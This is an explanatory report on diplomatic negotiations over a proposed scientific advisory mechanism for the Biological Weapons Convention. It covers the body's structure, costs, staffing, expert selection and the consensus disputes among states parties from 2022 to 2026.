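# Design debates over the proposed science and technology advisory mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention

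## The treaty, the negotiation and the draft on the table

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the 1972 treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It entered into force in 1975. The countries bound by it, its states parties, hold a Review Conference about every five years to make the main decisions, and a shorter Meeting of States Parties in the years between. Since 2023 they have been negotiating over a standing body of scientists that would follow developments in biology and advise them on what those developments mean for the treaty. The disputes concern who would sit on this advisory mechanism, who would pay for it, what it would be allowed to study, and what would happen to its advice.

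Under the treaty's general purpose criterion, any biological agent or toxin is prohibited unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The treaty does not list forbidden germs. Richard Guthrie, who reports daily from the meetings for the BioWeapons Prevention Project, points out in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the ban therefore covers even pathogens and toxins that nobody has yet discovered. The criterion also means that the same culture or machine can be lawful in one laboratory and unlawful in another, and telling the two cases apart takes knowledge of current science.

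The treaty came without an organisation to run it or a system for checking compliance. The Ad Hoc Group, a negotiating forum of member states, worked on a legally binding protocol for such checks but failed to agree on one in 2001 (Tucker, *The Fifth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC)*). The Convention has an Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a secretariat of four people inside the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, but no standing source of scientific advice. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has both its own organisation and a Scientific Advisory Board.

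### From Article XII to the 2022 mandate

Article XII of the Convention provides for a review of how the treaty is working and requires it to take account of new scientific and technological developments. It does not specify who should assess these developments or how. In practice, states wrote national papers for the Review Conferences and the secretariat compiled background documents. In April 2022, the committee preparing that year's conference asked the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) for an additional background document on new science, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

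Between conferences, the work fell to Meetings of Experts, where officials and invited scientists gave presentations. From 2012 to 2015, science was a standing item at these five-day meetings, which also covered several other subjects (UN, 2015). Later, a separate Meeting of Experts dealt only with science and technology, and a concept note from the chairperson of its 2020 meeting is among the 2022 conference working papers listed by UNODA, the UN disarmament office. States could hear a good deal of science at these meetings, but nobody was responsible for assessing it and writing down what it meant for the Convention.

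Two earlier proposals were meant to fill that gap. Australia, Japan and New Zealand proposed annual reviews of relevant science in 2011, and Russia proposed a scientific advisory committee in 2016. The 2011 conference made science a regular agenda item but created no body to assess it. The 2016 conference could not agree even on a programme of work for the following years, and left that to the Meeting of States Parties in 2017. Russia, which made the 2016 proposal, and Iran are the two delegations that have raised objections in the recent sessions.

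The present mandate dates from the Ninth Review Conference in 2022. Paragraph 19 of its decisions, which the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces, commits states "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism that would review and assess relevant science and advise them, but it does not create the mechanism. The same paragraph directs a Working Group, open to all states parties, to make "appropriate recommendations" so that states can establish the mechanism later. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the conference, recalled in August 2026 that states had come quite close to setting up the body at the conference but were not ready.

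### How the Working Group negotiates

The Working Group's mandate covers seven topics, including verification, national laws and help for countries under biological attack, plus the advisory mechanism and a second mechanism for international cooperation. States gave it 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026, or 60 in all. It decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a text.

Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, the Chair since August 2024, circulates successive versions of a single draft final report, colour-coded by level of agreement. States have accepted green text in a formal session and yellow text only in informal talks. The rest is uncoloured, with rival proposals in square brackets. Even green text is agreed *ad referendum*, meaning provisionally, until states agree the whole document. India stated this rule in its usual words, "nothing is agreed until everything is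 agreed", on the morning of 21 August 2026, according to the UN transcript of the meeting.

Turning yellow paragraphs green had gone fairly smoothly until the August 2026 session, when a delegation objected to the first yellow paragraph and more objections followed. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a visibly frustrated Chair asking delegations why they were refusing wording in plenary that they had accepted in informal talks. Meyer had already set aside the role of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the annual Meeting of States Parties for the time being. The next day he added a third subject, unilateral coercive measures, which are in essence trade sanctions. Most of the remaining disputes went to small groups that met in private.

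The small groups worked faster but put small delegations at some disadvantage, since several have only one person available most of the time. On the last afternoon, Australia declined to immediately approve a text on confidence-building measures because it had not been able to attend every meeting, though it dropped the reservation before the session closed.

### The attempt at early agreement in December 2024

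States might already have adopted the advisory mechanism at a Special Conference. Paragraph 16 of the 2022 decisions allows them to consider the Working Group's report at such a conference before the next Review Conference, and in December 2024 the Chair was trying to use that route. He proposed adopting the science and cooperation mechanisms in 2025 and continuing work on the other topics afterwards.

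Late on Thursday 12 December, in a closed meeting, Russia questioned whether paragraph 16 also applied to the two mechanisms. The talks stopped that night, according to CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024). Paragraph 16 provides for a single report, which the Working Group adopts by consensus when it has completed its work. If the mechanisms have to be part of that report, states cannot have them until they have also agreed on verification and all the other issues before the group.

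Meyer told the plenary the next morning that on this course the mechanisms would "at best – be born old". CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) prints the speech in full and records nearly 40 interventions after it, many expressing regret. Bencini rejected Russia's reading of the text he had steered through in 2022. France had a declaration ready for states that wanted to call a Special Conference, and the United Kingdom, speaking also for the United States, confirmed that the conference would be held if a majority asked for it. The session closed without adopting even a procedural report.

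The 2022 wording allows both readings. Paragraph 16 describes one report at the end of the work, while the paragraphs on the mechanisms provide for recommendations without mentioning that report. Because decisions require consensus, this ambiguity favours states that prefer to wait. The Special Conference did not take place in 2025, and the Chair's draft now combines the seven topics in Annex I, the cooperation mechanism in Annex II and the advisory mechanism in Annex III. States are negotiating the single package that Russia's reading requires, although Russia did not win the legal argument.

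### Why the science text waits for other texts

The science mechanism has been linked to a cooperation mechanism since the 2022 mandate. Paragraph 18 of the 2022 decisions provides for a mechanism to support Article X, under which states undertake to share equipment, materials and knowledge for the peaceful use of biology. The next paragraph provides for the science mechanism in nearly the same words. In the draft of October 2025, the cooperation mechanism has a voluntary fund for projects and a steering group of 20 states. According to CBW Events, drafters mirror elements of one mechanism in the other because some delegates believe the two need equal prominence. In August 2026, states reordered several paragraphs to keep the two mechanisms parallel.

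Pairing the advisory mechanism with cooperation is probably a bargain. A country with little biotechnology of its own has more to gain from training and equipment than from a report on gene synthesis, and the pairing gives it a reason to accept both. But cooperation also raises an older dispute over export controls. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge the denial of an export licence, while exporting countries insist on their sovereign right to refuse a sale that might help someone make a weapon. After the August session, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* singled out the advisory mechanism as an area of measurable progress and described transfer controls as still deeply contested.

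States also disagree about who may contribute to the cooperation fund. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not, and the United States objected to text that would let donors other than states parties pay in. Any of these disputes could hold up the text on scientific advice, even though they don't concern it.

Verification is a similar obstacle. States broadly agree that the 2027 Review Conference should set up a further working group on compliance and verification. They disagree about its mandate, especially the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", which is carried over from 2022. Some states maintain that a verification system works only if it is legally binding. Others accept a legally binding core but want to explore voluntary measures around it. Paragraph 16 of Annex I dealt with this issue in February 2026, and after a round of consultations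 the Dutch facilitator could only recommend returning to the Chair's original wording.

On the afternoon of 18 August 2026, that dispute held up the text on the science advisory mechanism. The UN's *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, a transcript made by speech recognition, shows the Chair going through the yellow passages on the mechanism one at a time. When he came to the paragraph on its leadership, Russia said it could accept the text once "paragraph 16" was green. It also withheld agreement on the paragraph about the topics experts would discuss, and then on a sentence providing for up to ten replacement experts. When pressed on whether it had any problem with the replacements, Russia named none and said it would reserve its position until other delegations confirmed paragraph 16 of Annex I, which they had already accepted informally.

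The paragraph 16 that Russia meant in August is in the verification section of the Chair's draft. The paragraph 16 of December 2024 is a different one, which belongs to the 2022 decisions and concerns the final report. Numbering can shift between versions, but paragraph 18 of the August draft still listed the subjects for the verification group, as it had in the earlier text, where the group's mandate came two paragraphs before the list. So paragraph 16 was almost certainly still the mandate with the disputed words. The United States had raised questions about "legally-binding" in the verification text the day before, which may be why the paragraph had stayed yellow.

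Russia was withholding agreement, the one means of pressure that a consensus process gives every delegation, and it had a fair complaint that others had gone back on informal agreements. The Chair told Russia that no other delegation was taking this line. By the end of the week, states had moved past the blockage on the science text and marked the paragraph on topics green, along with most of the one on leadership. The dispute took up part of an afternoon in a five-day session, although nobody had stated an objection to the sentences being held up.

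### The time left and the price of failure

The share of the draft marked green or yellow rose from about 60 per cent at the opening of the February 2026 session to 75 per cent at its close. On 18 August, 90.6 per cent was green. At the close on 21 August, green and yellow together made up 93.5 per cent, according to the UN transcript of the last meeting, in which the Chair compared the work to climbing in the Himalayas, where the trouble lies in the last steps. These percentages measure the amount of text and give little indication of how hard the rest will be to agree. The words "by consensus", for example, are still in brackets in several paragraphs, and they determine whether a single expert or a single government can block the new body.

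In 2023 the BWC Working Group scheduled its report for the end of 2025 if states agreed, and otherwise for 2026. The December 2025 session ended without a report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). As of 5 December 2026, the group has five working days left, at its tenth session from 7 to 11 December, which UNODA lists for the Palais des Nations in Geneva. The Meeting of States Parties follows from 14 to 16 December and will set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference.

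Even success in December would produce only recommendations, because only the conference can decide to create the body. Meyer has warned that the report may have to be written so that the 2027 conference can put parts of it into effect immediately. Otherwise, states could have to wait until the following conference in 2032.

If the session fails, no state is bound by the green text. On his last working day in Geneva, Bencini told delegates that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and that they would be back where they were in 2021, before the mandate existed, because nobody would repeat the exercise. He is attached to a process he helped create, and he said he hoped the warning would make delegations more flexible. But Guthrie, who has no text to defend, argues much the same in CBW Events, writing that many states would not want to spend another four years on a process that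 might yield nothing, and that it is hard to see what the 2027 conference could then achieve.

Some individual delegates, though no delegation as such, have begun to wonder about moving the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Its scope would cover investigations of alleged use and scientific advice to support them. The Protocol has no counterpart to Article X, so states would have no second mechanism to balance against the advisory one. That would remove one of the worst obstacles, but also what many states want most from the present package. Advice tied to a ban on use would also be a poor fit for the BWC's questions about research and production.

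The other way to break the deadlock is to vote, which the rules of procedure allow. But states have never voted under the Convention, and most hesitate to start because they fear being in the minority on a later vote.

### The three parts of the draft mechanism

The draft of 1 October 2025 contains the fullest version of the design, and its three-part structure has remained in place through the sessions since. Each state party could nominate one expert to the Review Group, the larger standing body, which would carry out a first, general review of the topics that states set. The Reporting Committee, with up to 25 experts, would develop that review into findings and recommendations. Temporary working groups of up to 15 specialists would each study one question in depth.

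## An open body or a small panel: structure, staff and cost

The two standing bodies in the draft are a compromise between two older ideas. Some states wanted a panel of about 20 selected scientists, and others wanted a meeting to which every state party could send its own. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021) describes both models and a third that combines them. The study, for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, drew on 20 advisory bodies in other fields, 19 interviews and a survey answered by 42 of the then 183 states parties. In the survey, 23 states preferred a limited membership and 12 preferred some form of open participation. Under a quarter of states parties responded, so these figures only illustrate the split.

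### Three models and their backers

The small panel resembles the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In the UNIDIR version, 20 to 30 experts would serve for up to two three-year terms. They would meet for a week to discuss the science and later for three days to write. Returning members get to know the treaty and the officials who use their reports, and a group of that size can draft a text together. In 2016, Russia proposed a committee of 20, appointed by the Convention's three regional groups (Western, Eastern European and Non-Aligned). In 2019, Germany, with the Netherlands and Sweden, proposed a forum of 21.

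But 25 people cannot cover all the biology that matters to the Convention. The OPCW board has 25 members and still brings in guest speakers and temporary working groups. A small panel also leaves most states without a national on it. Nor is a small panel necessarily independent. Revill and colleagues cite a doctoral thesis on the OPCW board by Katie Smallwood, who found that some members had very close relationships with their national delegations.

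Under the open model, any interested state could send one or two experts, at its own expense, to a week-long meeting each year. The United States and the United Kingdom proposed versions of this in 2016. Finland, Norway and Sweden did too, in a joint paper, so Sweden has backed both models. A larger group covers more specialisms, and a scientist from a country with little biotechnology can learn from the others and make contacts. Some states also believe, as a matter of principle, that everyone should be able to take part in any discussion under the Convention.

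The main objection to an open body is that a government can send whoever it likes. One interviewee with experience of such bodies told UNIDIR researchers that large open meetings can look like "a political endeavour". The participants also change from year to year, so fewer of them know the Convention well enough to write advice that states can use.

The United States and the United Kingdom wanted the open body and Russia the small one, so support does not divide consistently by wealth or bloc. Backers of the two designs also seem to mean different things by access. The International Science Council (2025), which represents scientific organisations, argues that all states parties should get timely advice whatever their scientific resources. A good report from a small panel might achieve that better than an open meeting, at least for a country with no specialist to send. But a report would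 not give that country a say in what the experts discuss, or train its scientists.

UNIDIR's hybrid begins with a one-week open technical meeting, perhaps attached to a scientific conference. A rapporteur from the ISU writes a factual report, and a committee of 20 experts uses it to prepare briefings and, where appropriate, recommendations. This takes more organising, and states have to wait for two rounds of work to finish. A fully open body and a small panel might differ less in practice than in design, because the panel would need outside specialists and many states would not attend the open body.

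In 2023 each of the pure models still had supporters in the Working Group, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP). By 2024 most delegates who stated a preference were happy with the hybrid. According to CBW Events, this was because most of them found the elements they wanted in it, even if it included others they were less keen on. This explains why diplomats could accept the design, but not whether it would produce better advice.

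### The trial of 2023 and 2024

The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, tested the hybrid with the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. They had planned a single meeting but split it in two to match the model. The open body met online on 14 November 2023, in morning and afternoon sessions with identical agendas so that people in different time zones could take part. It was meant to narrow a broad subject, artificial intelligence (AI) and the life sciences, for a smaller group. That group met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024, with 38 participants from 32 countries, and 20 observers joined online.

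The participants in Trieste had roles such as chair, rapporteur, science adviser and Implementation Support Unit. After three briefings and a general discussion, they split into two groups, which both considered how AI could help or harm biotechnology and international cooperation, and how it could help or harm security. The science adviser drafted the report overnight and revised it after further discussion.

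The participants did produce advice that a diplomat could use. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*, they saw AI-enabled protein design as immediately relevant to the treaty because someone could use it to design toxins. They noted that the software yields only a digital design, and that making the substance still takes a laboratory and skilled people. They suggested that a temporary working group of virologists, biochemists and AI specialists study the issue further, and that states would benefit from a primer on AI tools.

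It is less clear that two stages worked better than one. The groups in Trieste raised many of the same issues as the online session. The report of the meeting attributes this to the breadth of the subject, but the open session was supposed to deal with that breadth, and the four questions were still very broad. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024) concludes that the hybrid "is not a political compromise" and offers tangible benefits. However, the organisers were judging their own exercise and had no single-stage meeting to compare it with.

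The practical lessons are more solid. Some participants needed help with visas, as would some members of a real body. Name tags without countries helped people to speak as individuals. The subject needed social scientists as well as biologists. The organisers estimated that a report drafted overnight in Trieste would take an established board about a month.

Because academies ran the trial, it could not show how the body would work once governments were involved. The organisers chose the subject, invited everyone and picked the experts for their credentials ahead of nationality, whereas in the proposed body states would set the topics and nominate the experts. The Trieste group also made no recommendations, which governments would be most likely to dispute. Participants endorsed the report only informally, so the exercise provides little evidence of how experts would cope with a consensus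 rule when one of them objects. The "small" body also had 38 people, one and a half times the size of the one states are now negotiating.

### The hybrid in the draft

Under the October 2025 draft, the Review Group would meet for four days within 90 days of the annual Meeting of States Parties. That meeting usually falls in December, so the group would meet by about mid-March. The Reporting Committee would then meet twice for three days after receiving the group's review, and both the review and the committee's report would go to the next Meeting of States Parties. States would therefore wait about a year for a response to a question they assigned in December.

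The same chair and two vice-chairs would lead both bodies. Under the draft decision, the committee's members would also come from the Review Group, so the people writing the recommendations would normally have heard the group's earlier discussion. The attached terms of reference don't repeat that condition. A state with no expert in the Review Group could send an observer and submit an expert's views in writing, which would help countries with few specialists to spare.

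In August 2026, states agreed on a text that strengthened the larger body, the Review Group. It would report to them every year, with a compilation every five years for the Review Conference. In the 2025 draft, its main role was to do preparatory work for the committee.

The proposed committee size of 25 was familiar from the OPCW board, which had started with 20 members. In August 2025 the Chair of the Working Group cited the General Committee that each Review Conference appoints as a precedent for choosing a small group. CBW Events describes that committee as about the same size. The October draft had "up to 25" members in the decision and "25" in the terms of reference. When the December session closed, states had reached only page 21 of the 29-page text, and the science annex came last. They settled on "up to 25" on 12 February 2026.

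CBW Events calls this a key decision but records no argument for the number. The words "up to" may matter more than the figure, because they presumably let the committee start work with, say, 22 members. If membership were fixed at 25, a dispute over the last few names could leave the committee incomplete and open to challenge.

The Convention had 187 states parties in July 2024. If every member of the 25-seat committee came from a different country, about 13 per cent of states parties would have a national on it at any one time. With the draft's general term of three years and no reappointments, it would take more than 22 years for every state to have a turn. The Review Group is therefore the only part of the mechanism where most governments can count on having an expert.

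### Meetings and who pays for them

The draft provides for ten days of regular meetings a year, four for the Review Group and six for the Reporting Committee. People could attend the Review Group's meeting in person or online, while the committee would hold both of its meetings in person. Any additional meetings could take either form. States had not agreed on the format by the end of the February 2026 session. Some delegations stressed the benefits of meeting face to face and others the low cost of meeting online, and someone asked what would happen in another pandemic.

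Both standing bodies would have interpretation in the six official UN languages, and temporary working groups would have it if the chair asked. The parallel steering group for the cooperation mechanism would work in English, with interpretation on request if there was money for it. Fuller interpretation makes sense for the science body, since a microbiologist who works in French or Arabic may not be able to argue a technical point in English. But it is expensive, and the UNIDIR estimates don't include it.

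Assessed contributions, the shares that states parties must pay, would cover the ten meeting days, administrative support and the costs of the committee's members. In February 2026 states confirmed that these contributions would pay for the committee's experts and agreed that temporary working groups could be funded from a mix of assessed and voluntary contributions.

The October draft does not cover travel for Review Group members. This weakens the case for an open body, because the countries with the least biotechnology are often those that would struggle to send someone. At UNIDIR's 2021 travel rates, bringing one expert from each of 187 states to Geneva for four days would cost roughly $620,000, which is probably why nobody has added it to the text. Online attendance would help, but remote participants would miss the corridor conversations and much of the contact with other scientists.

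A sponsorship programme would be a cheaper answer. The ISU already runs one for the Working Group, and it brought 33 experts from developing countries to the August 2026 session with money from the European Union and five states, including Kazakhstan and the Philippines (CBW Events lists all the donors). But it depends on donors. In the UNIDIR survey, 33 of 40 states were willing to help pay for the meetings, but only 17 for experts from poorer countries and 14 for all participants.

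Donors could have even more influence over the temporary working groups. Under the October 2025 text, a group would be formed only after "receipt of sufficient resources". If assessed contributions did not cover the groups, one on a topic that interested a rich state could start while another waited for a sponsor. Voluntary funding also makes planning hard. A member of the UN Environment Programme's scientific panel told the UNIDIR researchers that not having an assured budget had made it very hard to bring people together. In 2016 Russia wanted states to pay for one five-day session a year, with any further sessions or working groups at no extra cost to them. The present text is more generous, but in February delegates were still asking who would decide the financial arrangements for a group set up between conferences.

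### What the Implementation Support Unit would do

The ISU would do most of the administration. It would circulate nominations and CVs, send out notices and agendas, arrange interpretation, distribute findings to national contact points and help the chair assemble each temporary working group. The draft does not specify who would write the reports. In UNIDIR's hybrid, an ISU rapporteur writes the first report, and in Trieste the organisers appointed a science adviser to do the drafting. If the new staff only organise meetings, scientists with other jobs will have to write the reports.

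Nearly all states in the UNIDIR survey wanted the supporting office to organise meetings and handle communications, but they were less keen on it contributing to the science. Of 40 respondents, 17 favoured one extra full-time post, eight a part-time post and seven a dedicated secretariat. Five thought the ISU, which then had three people, could manage as it was. By comparison, the European Union's panel of seven chief scientific advisers has a support unit of 20 staff.

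The BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft is inconsistent about how many posts the ISU would gain. Annex III, on the advisory mechanism, adds three full-time posts solely for that mechanism. Annex I also adds three posts, for a total of seven, but these would cover everything new in the package, including the two mechanisms, a training programme for states' annual declarations, a database of offers of help after a biological attack, and a portal linking the existing databases. If the annexes mean the same three posts, those posts can't be solely for the advisory mechanism, and if they mean different ones, the total should be ten.

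In February 2026 states agreed the staffing paragraph in Annex I but left the numbers blank, reasoning that nobody could know how many staff were needed until the rest of the document was finished. That order is reasonable, but it leaves one of the main costs undecided until the end. One person could probably run the calendar and the correspondence, but two standing bodies, reports in six languages and one or two temporary groups would also need someone with a scientific background. A third of three people's time therefore looks too little, and two or three dedicated posts look realistic.

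The Implementation Support Unit (ISU) already relies on more people than its four established posts provide. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five officers and an intern from the ISU at that meeting. Recruitment could also be difficult if the mechanism's future is uncertain. Under the October draft, the mechanism's mandate would need renewal at the next Review Conference, while in February some delegations wanted the mechanism to continue unless a conference decided to end it.

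### The likely bill

The draft contains no cost estimate, but UNIDIR's 2021 figures allow a rough one. The last column of the table applies them to the October 2025 design, with two three-day committee meetings for 25 people, a four-day Review Group whose members pay their own way, and three ISU posts at the grade UNIDIR assumed (P4, a mid-career professional). The translation figure is the one UNIDIR gave for its hybrid.

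| Yearly cost in US dollars | Small panel | Open body | UNIDIR hybrid | October 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' travel and subsistence | 166,150 | 82,400 | 155,408 | 146,300 |
| Meeting rooms | 6,160 | 3,850 | 6,160 | 7,700 |
| Translation of reports | 44,200 | 44,200 | 49,725 | 49,725 |
| ISU posts | 188,580 (one) | 188,580 (one) | 188,580 (one) | 565,740 (three) |
| Total without interpretation | 405,090 | 319,030 | 399,873 | 769,465 |

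The choice between an open body and a small panel, which took up much of the early debate, changes the annual cost by less than $90,000. Staffing affects the cost far more. Three posts account for nearly three quarters of the estimate for the current draft, and with one post the total would fall to about $392,000. Holding one of the committee's two meetings online would save around $75,000, close to the $77,400 that UNIDIR allowed for bringing 20 experts from low- and middle-income countries to Geneva for a week. States could use that saving to pay for a more open Review Group.

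Inflation since 2021 and interpretation would push the total up, perhaps by a good deal, but most governments would still pay little. Revill and colleagues calculated that many states would pay less than $100 a year towards any of their three models, because the assessment scale puts most of the burden on large economies. Even if the total doubled, those states would pay less than $200. The increase is large for the Convention itself, however. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* reports that in 2017 the ISU estimated the cost of holding the Meetings of States Parties from 2017 to 2020 at $208,100, and a single P4 post costs nearly that much in a year. Small savings therefore still matter. In August 2026, states agreed to meet "informally" to fill vacancies on the Reporting Committee, so as not to pay for a formal meeting.

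Assessed contributions are reliable only if states pay them. The draft would urge states to pay on time and offer a payment plan to any that has fallen behind for three years or more. It would also introduce a five-year budget with a 5 per cent contingency and raise the target for the Convention's reserve, the Working Capital Fund, to a year's costs, though contributions to the reserve would stay voluntary. A mechanism with salaried staff would be more vulnerable to late payment than the present system, because a meeting can be shortened when money runs out but salaries are due every month.

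Under the October 2025 draft, the annual Meeting of States Parties would handle the mechanism's budget between Review Conferences. The December 2025 meeting had the Convention's financial situation on its agenda, but states parties could not agree on the programme of work or the rules of procedure, and the meeting closed on the first of its three scheduled days.

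## How experts would be chosen and kept independent

Each state party would name one expert to the Review Group, and nobody else would have to approve the choice. Under the BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft, the expert should know a relevant scientific or technical field, and other states would see a short résumé at least 45 days before the group met. But the draft gives no one the power to reject an unqualified nominee. In August 2026 states agreed that governments would send their appointments to the ISU within 60 days and that the group would then begin work. That should keep a slow government from holding up the others.

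The Reporting Committee is harder, because states would have to pick up to 25 people from what could be well over a hundred candidates.

### From nomination to the Reporting Committee

In the October draft, any state could nominate one or more candidates, and the Review Conference would appoint the committee after consultations. The criteria included publications, professional work, distinctions and international experience, with a preference for people who already knew the Convention. Candidates could come from universities, research institutes, industry, and "defence and military organisations". The draft did not specify who would compile the nominations into a list.

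According to CBW Events, a two-step procedure began to gain support in February 2026. The chair of the advisory mechanism would consult states and compile a list of "members-elect" from their nominations, and the Review Conference would then adopt the list as a package. Compared with approving names one at a time, this would discourage a government from objecting to a rival's scientist, because the objection would also put its own candidate at risk. But if the conference did not adopt the package, there would be no committee.

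On 11 February, France asked what would happen if the Review Conference could not agree on the 25 members, since states might then have to wait five years to try again. It wanted a "Plan B". According to the UN transcript, the Chair of the Working Group, Ambassador Meyer, postponed the question and got agreement on a shorter paragraph that left out who nominates and who appoints the members. On 21 August, states accepted two more paragraphs on the committee's composition, but only after setting aside the words "by consensus". If those words are restored, a single government could still leave the committee without members.

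### The chair who has to come first

The two-step procedure has a start-up problem, which CBW Events pointed out in the same week. The chair has to be in office before the Review Conference to compile the list, but the 2027 conference is supposed to create the mechanism, so there would be no chair before then. The invitation to nominate candidates also has to go out well before the conference. If committee members come from the Review Group, as many delegations want, that group has to exist early too.

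A change in how the chair is chosen has since made this harder. In the October draft, the annual Meeting of States Parties, or the Review Conference in years when it met, would appoint the chair and two vice-chairs to one-year terms. Governments would nominate candidates from the Review Group three months ahead. In the text that states discussed in August 2026, the Review Group appoints all three from among its own members. By 20 August, states had agreed on most of that paragraph, with two phrases still in brackets.

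Letting the experts choose their own leaders keeps governments out of the decision and avoids the dispute over what the annual meeting may decide. But the Review Group now has to meet before it can have a chair, and there can be no list until the chair takes office.

CBW Events sees a strong case for a one-off arrangement. The October draft begins to provide for one: the President of the conference would help set up the mechanism by liaising with states, with support from the ISU. The President could do the chair's job once and compile the first list from nominations sent in before the 2027 conference. The conference could instead create the Review Group and let a later annual meeting appoint the committee, but Russia, for one, does not want the annual meeting to have that kind of power. If states choose neither option, the committee might not start work until after the 2032 conference.

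### Terms and vacancies

Under the October draft, members of both standing bodies would generally serve three-year terms, renewable once. In the first round, some members chosen by lottery would serve only two years, so that the whole membership didn't change at once. A separate paragraph on the Reporting Committee left its term blank.

A three-year term is a poor fit for a committee appointed by a conference that meets every five years. Members chosen in 2027 would finish in 2029 or 2030, but the next conference is not due until 2032. Renewals could cover the gap for members willing to stay, but the draft does not specify who would grant them. A five-year term would be simpler, although two consecutive terms would keep the same person on the committee for a decade.

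States have made more progress on how to replace experts who leave early. Under the October draft, the President of the Review Conference would appoint a replacement after consulting states. In February, delegates discussed letting either the state concerned or the mechanism's chair choose instead. Many preferred the chair, because a state that can replace its own expert seems to be sending a representative.

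Under the rule agreed on 21 August, which follows neither option, the Review Conference would draw up a list of up to ten reserves. The ISU would tell all states about any vacancy, and states would "meet informally" to choose a replacement from the list. Iran asked where and how they would meet. Pakistan, which had led the small group on the text, replied that they could meet online. Russia accepted the paragraph except for a bracketed reference to the Meeting of States Parties.

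The United Nations transcript of that morning also shows a misunderstanding about who the reserves would be. The United States wanted to specify that replacements come from the Review Group, like the committee's original members. Russia said they could be people from outside the group whom states had proposed as possible substitutes for their own experts. The United States withdrew its edit but said it would have to look again at the text on the reserve list. On Russia's reading, someone could join the committee without having taken part in the Review Group's discussions.

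### Regional and gender balance

The rules could reserve a fixed number of seats for each of the Convention's regional groups, or they could give whoever selects the experts a general duty to ensure regional balance. The October 2025 draft contains only a general duty. Under it, consultations on the committee should "result in an equitable geographical distribution and gender balance", and the chair and vice-chairs should reflect as wide a geographical basis as possible. Russia's 2016 proposal for a committee appointed by the three regional groups came closer to a quota, but no delegation asked for fixed seats when states debated the wording in August 2026.

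If a selection is challenged under fixed seats, anyone can count the members from each group to check whether the conference followed the rule. Under a general duty to be equitable, states would have to argue about whether a committee with, say, 15 of its 25 members from one group met that standard.

On 18 August, delegations disagreed about how strongly the text should require geographical balance in selecting experts. The text called for selection "with due reflection of" equitable geographic distribution. Niger proposed "reflecting equitable geographical representation" instead, explaining that "due reflection" required only a best effort, while it wanted an actual outcome. Cuba, South Africa, Panama, Algeria, Thailand and Iran spoke in favour of Niger's proposal or of the word "representation", but they did so before Niger pointed out that its full wording had not been captured. China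 backed a version that kept "due reflection". The UN transcript therefore shows wide support for the word "representation" but less certain support for a guaranteed result.

Delegations also disagreed about how to word the provision on gender. Cuba, South Africa, Panama, Algeria, Thailand and Spain wanted "gender balance", which is standard UN wording. Russia and Iran preferred "equal opportunities for participation of men and women", and China could accept either. "Gender balance" refers to the body's actual membership, whereas the requirement for equal opportunities could be met even if an open competition selected only men.

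The United States opposed all the bracketed language on regions and gender. When Meyer asked whether it could join the consensus, it answered "regrettably, we cannot" and gave no reason. It had also tried in February to remove such references. The current US administration has opposed gender and diversity language across the UN, which probably explains its position.

Other delegations gave reasons for objecting when Pakistan presented a compromise on 21 August. Spain said that "gender balance" was already a concession and that it would not dilute the wording further. Panama argued that Latin America, Africa and Europe have different vulnerabilities, which a body without members from all three could miss. Uganda, which has frequent disease outbreaks, said it would be shocked if people discussed issues that affected it without such representation. It also asked what the point was of agreeing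 on language that states later undid. Cuba and Togo objected too, and Pakistan left the paragraph open for more consultations, according to the UN transcript.

Uganda's argument about outbreaks is the most persuasive, because it concerns what the experts would know as well as which countries get a seat. A committee that advises on telling a natural outbreak from a deliberate one needs people who have worked on outbreaks. The October criteria might not select them, since publications and international distinctions favour scientists from well-funded universities. This is a good reason to keep some duty of balance, but not to fix the number of seats. Countries with few scientists also need the timely advice that the International Science Council called for, whether or not they have someone on the committee.

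### Conflict-of-interest statements

An expert might own shares in a vaccine company, receive grants from a defence ministry or work in a laboratory that the committee is discussing. The October draft had fairly detailed rules for such conflicts of interest. Members would disclose any conflict to the chair, who would inform the others and could ask the member to stay out of the matter. Any state or member who knew of someone else's conflict was supposed to report it.

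A code of conduct also required honesty and impartiality and barred members from favoring any person or interest. If a member broke it, the chair would first try to resolve the problem with the member and, if necessary, with the government that nominated them. The chair and vice-chairs could then suspend or dismiss the member.

States debated a more modest paragraph on 18 August 2026. It said that members of the Reporting Committee and temporary working groups "should submit a statement of conflicts of interest" to the ISU if any of their activities could affect their impartiality or the appearance of it. It did not mention the Review Group. Germany recalled that earlier versions had dealt with consequences, but that this language had been removed during the talks.

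Russia saw no need for the paragraph on declaring conflicts of interest. It said the government that nominates an expert is responsible for checking for conflicts, and states could add this check to their national selection criteria. It also said that Russia has no practice of making such declarations, and warned that groundless accusations could block an expert's work. Canada replied that scientists make these declarations all the time, and that the purpose is not to punish anyone. Australia said a conflict need not keep someone off the body, because the body could find ways to limit the conflict's effect. The United States added that a person with no conflicts might also have less useful experience, and that governments can judge advice better when they know the adviser's background.

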